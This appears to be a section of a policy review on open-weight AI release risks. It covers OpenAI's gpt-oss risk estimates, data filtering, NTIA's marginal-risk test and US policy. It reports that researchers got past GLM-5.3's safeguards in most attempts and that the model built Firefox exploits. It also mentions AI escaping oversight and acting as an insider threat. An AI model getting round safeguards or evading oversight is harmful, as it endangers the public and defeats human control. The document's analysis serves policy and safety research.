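OpenAI tried to estimate the added risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to learn what a well-equipped attacker might achieve. Even these versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high capability in both fields. They may have slightly increased biological capabilities compared with other open models,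 but they didn't substantially advance the frontier.

This is much closer to what Kapoor and colleagues asked for than anything Brammer had in 2023, because it specifies an attacker and compares the model with existing ones. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and o3 isn't an ideal baseline, because its users faced safeguards and monitoring that don't exist for a downloaded model.

Other researchers have looked for safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times more than models with earlier safeguards, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. However, the models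 could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2025) lists 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and the monitoring of models after release. Developers have some promising techniques for publishing weights safely, but not a complete set of tools.

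### What this means for three of the ratings

For malicious use, the evidence supports a higher rating once a capable model can be downloaded. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment on the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed in 2024 that defenders would still have better access to the best tools for finding vulnerabilities. In this experiment, the defenders' fixes helped the attacker, and better access to AI helps defenders only if they can also deliver updates faster.

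It is harder to tell how much harm open models have done in practice. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had become open-weight by accident in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word.

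The wave doesn't settle the question, because defenders who find and report vulnerabilities also add to the number of disclosures, and Lambert doesn't trace the attacks to open models. The quiet period before the wave isn't strong evidence about Mythos either, since GLM-5.3 scored five points lower on Epoch AI's index.

The evidence on compliance failure is more consistent. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and sensitive biology tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the test, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which develops Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely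 hindered its tests of open models.

These results partly reflect the developer's choices, because a model not trained to refuse requests would comply just as readily on the developer's own server, at least until the developer added a filter. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a partial exception to Brammer's view that developers lose control at Level 6, because the developer's choice of data still limited what the models could do. None of these tests measured whether anyone can enforce a licence or a law against users. They also did not compare gated with ungated downloads, so they give no reason to rate Level 5 above Level 4 for either risk.

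There is still very little evidence on loss of control. AISI's simulated attacks measure how long a model can work without help, one of the abilities it would need to escape oversight, but the models were pursuing a goal the testers chose. The most capable models in AISI's tests have consistently been closed, which is another reason to doubt Brammer's low rating at Level 2. To find out whether downloading adds to the risk, researchers would have to compare how people supervise hosted and downloaded copies of the same model, and how those copies behave when unsupervised.

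## Reception of the report and the course of open-weights policy

Two cybersecurity publications covered Brammer's report in December 2023. Nihill, in *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks*, summarised it for CyberScoop in the week it came out, concentrating on malicious use and compliance failure. Nihill understates the risk of malicious use with modular API access (Level 3), giving it as low-medium, which is Brammer's rating for query access. Brammer rates modular access medium. Nihill also leaves out bias, the one risk that Brammer doesn't rate highest for fully open models. Mitchell (2023), in *Tech security group examines risks from increased access to AI foundation models*, described the report in Inside Cybersecurity as the result of a six-month effort with wide outreach to industry and academia.

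The praise in the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announcement came from people who had helped with the report. Chloe Autio, who also advises IST, said that the matrix gave policymakers "a necessary level of nuance". David Evan Harris wanted governments to adopt and enforce new policies quickly. Jeffrey Ladish was more cautious, saying that nobody knew what models would be able to do a year later or how dangerous they would be.

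There is little sign that the matrix influenced government policy. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA study that President Biden had ordered, describes openness as a spectrum in its background chapter, but it credits Solaiman and Shevlane and does not cite IST. Brammer took her gradient from the same two researchers, which is enough to explain the resemblance. The study also cites Seger and colleagues and the Llama 2 experiment, both of which Brammer had used. Google came closest to Brammer's wording when it recommended thinking in terms of a "gradient of access" in its comments to NTIA, but NTIA quotes the passage without Google's footnote, so the source of the phrase is unclear. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) does not cite Brammer's report either.

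### What IST built on the matrix

IST itself made the most use of the matrix. Its working group met again in January 2024, and experts repeatedly told the staff that policymakers needed advice on reducing the risks. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024) began with malicious use. Kangeter keeps Brammer's distinction between upstream and downstream risks but classifies remedies separately from the risks they address. For example, malicious use is a downstream risk, but a developer can reduce it upstream by removing dangerous material from the training data. Kangeter also lists loss of human control as a downstream risk, whereas Brammer had traced it to both developers and users.

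Kangeter divides the life of a model into seven stages and proposes remedies for each, sorted by the kind of misuse they might prevent. Kangeter says restrictions on use are hard to enforce for open models and recommends concentrating on the early stages instead, but does not go through the remedies for each level of openness. The last column of this table shows what would happen to one remedy from each stage.

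| Stage | One of Kangeter's remedies | Once users have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | Remove suspicious material from the training data | Still works, unless users train the model on new material |
| Model architecture | Security standards to prevent theft of the model | Pointless for a model that anyone can download |
| Training and evaluation | Red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers | Useful before release, but users can ignore later corrections |
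| Deployment | Monitor the model for misuse in real time | The developer can no longer do this |
| Application | Limit which apps others may build on the model | Works only where an app store or hosting company helps |
| User interaction | Prosecute offenders under existing law | Still possible, but offenders are harder to trace |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Give the public a way to report misuse | Reports still arrive, but the developer can't withdraw the model |

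The most durable remedies are applied before release, which supports Kangeter's advice. They also depend most on the developer's willingness to act, because nobody outside the company can clean its training data.

Kangeter's examples of misuse show that criminals and propagandists use AI, but not that they would do more harm with downloadable weights. In one, fraudsters imitated a company's chief financial officer on a video call and persuaded an employee to pay out $25 million. Kangeter does not say whether they used an open model. In another, groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel used OpenAI's models to write social media comments and invent biographies for fake accounts. They struggled to attract genuine responses, and OpenAI detected them.

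Brammer had left the balance between cyber attack and defence to a separate IST project. In *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, Tang, Saade and Kelly (2024) drew on published research, a survey and interviews with companies and threat researchers. They concluded that AI gave defenders a significant advantage in the near term, especially those who knew their own networks well and adopted it early. They thought that AI at that time made attackers and defenders faster and more thorough but did not give either side new abilities. That judgment is now out of date, because Anthropic's Mythos can build sophisticated exploits without help.

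The project was also meant to cover openness, but none of Tang and colleagues' five main conclusions compares open with closed models, and none of their seven recommendations concerns the release of weights. Defenders benefit from knowing their own networks whether attackers use open or closed models, but early adoption helps only if defenders get a capable model before attackers do.

IST next studied compliance failure. In *Navigating AI Compliance*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) examined eleven cases from other industries, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They distinguish between failures where leaders never commit to following the rules, where an organisation's procedures and training don't match its policies, and where employees or automated systems fail to follow a sound procedure. They also widen Brammer's definition to cover broken voluntary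 commitments and breaches of a company's own policies, even confidential ones.

This research adds to doubts about Brammer's low ratings for compliance failure at the closed end of the gradient. Many of the cases Tkeshelashvili and Saade describe involve organisations that broke rules while in full control of their products. Theranos, for example, sold blood tests that did not work as advertised, without properly validating the technology or submitting it to peer review. Secrecy helped the company hide the failure. A closed AI developer could hide one in the same way, although the study does not estimate how often this happens. The Institute for Security and Technology's sequel, *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2*, recommends, among other remedies, disclosing the results of model evaluations and making the behaviour of AI systems easier to explain.

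In March 2025, IST submitted comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards. NIST was revising its voluntary guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. In the comments, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), IST urged NIST to adopt Kangeter's seven stages because it considered the agency's own stages too coarse and too loosely ordered. It also wanted companies to check whether their measures against misuse were working and to consider that an AI model might become an insider threat. IST cited its four later reports as the basis for the comments, but not Brammer's, so its advice now relied on the lifecycle instead of the gradient.

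### NTIA's three-part test

NTIA published its study in July 2024, after two public events and 332 written comments. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it concentrated on marginal risk, and it turned the idea into three conditions. A risk (or a benefit) counts as marginal only if it meets all three:

1. It differs in size between models with widely available weights and comparable models without them.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including smaller AI models.
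3. It comes from future releases, over and above what people can already download.

NTIA uses "dual-use foundation models" to mean large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The third condition applies only to proposals to restrict weights, because a restriction has little effect on a model that is already public.

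Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that can write fraudulent emails that appear to come from banks. The first condition is probably met, since a fraudster can remove the refusals from a downloaded copy and has no account that a provider could close. The second is doubtful if a much smaller model writes equally convincing emails. The third is not met if people can already download ten similar models. NTIA would therefore see little reason to restrict this release, although Brammer rates malicious use medium-high or high for any downloadable model. Her matrix roughly covers the first condition by rating hosted and downloadable models differently, but it leaves out the other two.

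NTIA adds that publishing an unsafe model is not wise just because others already exist. Without this caveat, every developer except the first could use the third condition to justify publishing one.

The size limit was designed for the largest language models, so it can also exclude image generators that people use to make fake sexual images. NTIA acknowledges that many capable open models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, particularly for image generators. The largest version of Stable Diffusion had about 3 billion parameters when NTIA wrote.

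NTIA found the evidence too weak to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule them out permanently. Researchers can usually study a model's dangers only after it is built, and often only after its release, so proof that a restriction was necessary may come too late. NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose the second in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* and kept open the option of restricting some classes of model later.

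Monitoring meant that the government would collect evidence through research, audits and disclosures, including from developers of closed models. It would compare this evidence with thresholds set in advance and act on the result, if necessary by restricting access. NTIA wanted officials to track how long open models took to match closed ones, because the best closed models show what people will soon be able to download. In 2024, commenters disagreed about the length of this delay. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta said that no general estimate was possible. Based on its tests, AISI estimated that the delay in cybersecurity was about half a year by 2026, so the government would now have less time to act.

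### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House left the choice between open and closed release to developers and said that the government should support open models. This went further than NTIA's advice to wait for better evidence. The new administration treated American open models as an advantage in international competition.

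By late 2026 Congress was paying more attention to who had built an open model. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to adapt. The chairs considered this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up competing American open models.

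Brammer is concerned mainly with what users might do with a model, while the chairs fear harm to companies that depend on one. Some of the usual worries about Chinese technology don't apply to a downloaded model, because a company can run it on its own machines without sending data to the developer. But as NTIA noted in 2024, a company that builds a product on an open model can still introduce security vulnerabilities into the product. A gradient of access can't represent this risk well, since two models at Level 5 may differ greatly in how far their users can trust the developer.

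### The case for and against restricting weights

Supporters of open weights can now argue that American restrictions on them would achieve little. In its comments to NTIA, the research organisation RAND advised anyone trying to control open models to consider which foreign developers could build equally capable ones. By 2026 Chinese developers had built such models, including some of the strongest open ones. If American developers stopped publishing weights, attackers could still use the Chinese models, and American companies and researchers would have fewer alternatives to them.

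Supporters also say that a restriction could hinder research into the inner workings of models and keep security teams from practising against the same tools that foreign hackers use. NTIA considered using the same tools important for realistic exercises. A hosted model can help with some of this work, but its developer may refuse requests that look like attacks.

Those who favour restrictions have a good example of how releasing weights limits a developer's ability to stop misuse. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies. OpenAI had a commercial interest in keeping those models closed, but the technical point is correct. Publishing weights can also help a developer's rivals. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told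 NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own.

The models have also changed since NTIA gave its advice. In 2024 the agency considered the marginal risk in cybersecurity unclear, because attackers already had free hacking tools such as Metasploit and might not bother to change their methods. GLM-5.3 probably meets NTIA's first two conditions, judging by the Firefox experiment and the failure of the model's safeguards in testing.

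The third depends on how capable the next open model is. One that only matches existing open models would add little risk, but one as capable as the best closed models could add a great deal. NTIA's test therefore supports careful scrutiny of the few strongest releases more than it supports a general ban. It doesn't address foreign developers, whom an American rule would not bind.

### Later designs for access

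Brammer starts with a level of access and estimates the risk. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, instead proposes that developers test a model first and open it only as far as the results justify. A weak model could then be fully open while a dangerous one stayed behind an API, a distinction that Brammer's matrix can't make. Choosing the right tests is difficult. A developer has to find out what the model could do after an attacker has fine-tuned it, as OpenAI attempted with gpt-oss, and somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The approach also works better if someone other than the developer checks the results.

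Access can also depend on who the user is. NTIA gives the example of a developer that shares weights with vetted researchers but not with the public, and Anthropic offered Mythos to selected defenders without publishing its weights. *Beyond Release* considers both who gets access and what they get, and examines each component of a system separately. This is more precise than a single scale, since a developer may give a university the training data and a business customer only the output. It is also harder to summarise in a table. The main attraction of Brammer's matrix is that a legislator can read it in a minute.

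The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has studied a narrower group of users, the outside evaluators who test new models for dangerous abilities. In 2026 Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert examined the access developers give these evaluators. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the three found that access varied enormously between companies and countries. Developers and evaluators had no common framework for granting or revoking it and no standard way to manage login credentials. State-sponsored hackers could exploit these gaps. RUSI's Access-Risk Matrix is meant to help developers and evaluators assess the danger at each level of access.

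RUSI's matrix has a similar name to Brammer's, but it covers trusted testers rather than public release, so it does not update hers. It does expose a weakness in the alternative that she and Seger and colleagues prefer, which is to give vetted outsiders deeper access. That approach depends on the outsiders' security as well as their honesty, because a hacker who steals an evaluator's credentials may get the same access. The developer can revoke the credentials if it notices the theft, but it can't retrieve anything the hacker has already copied.
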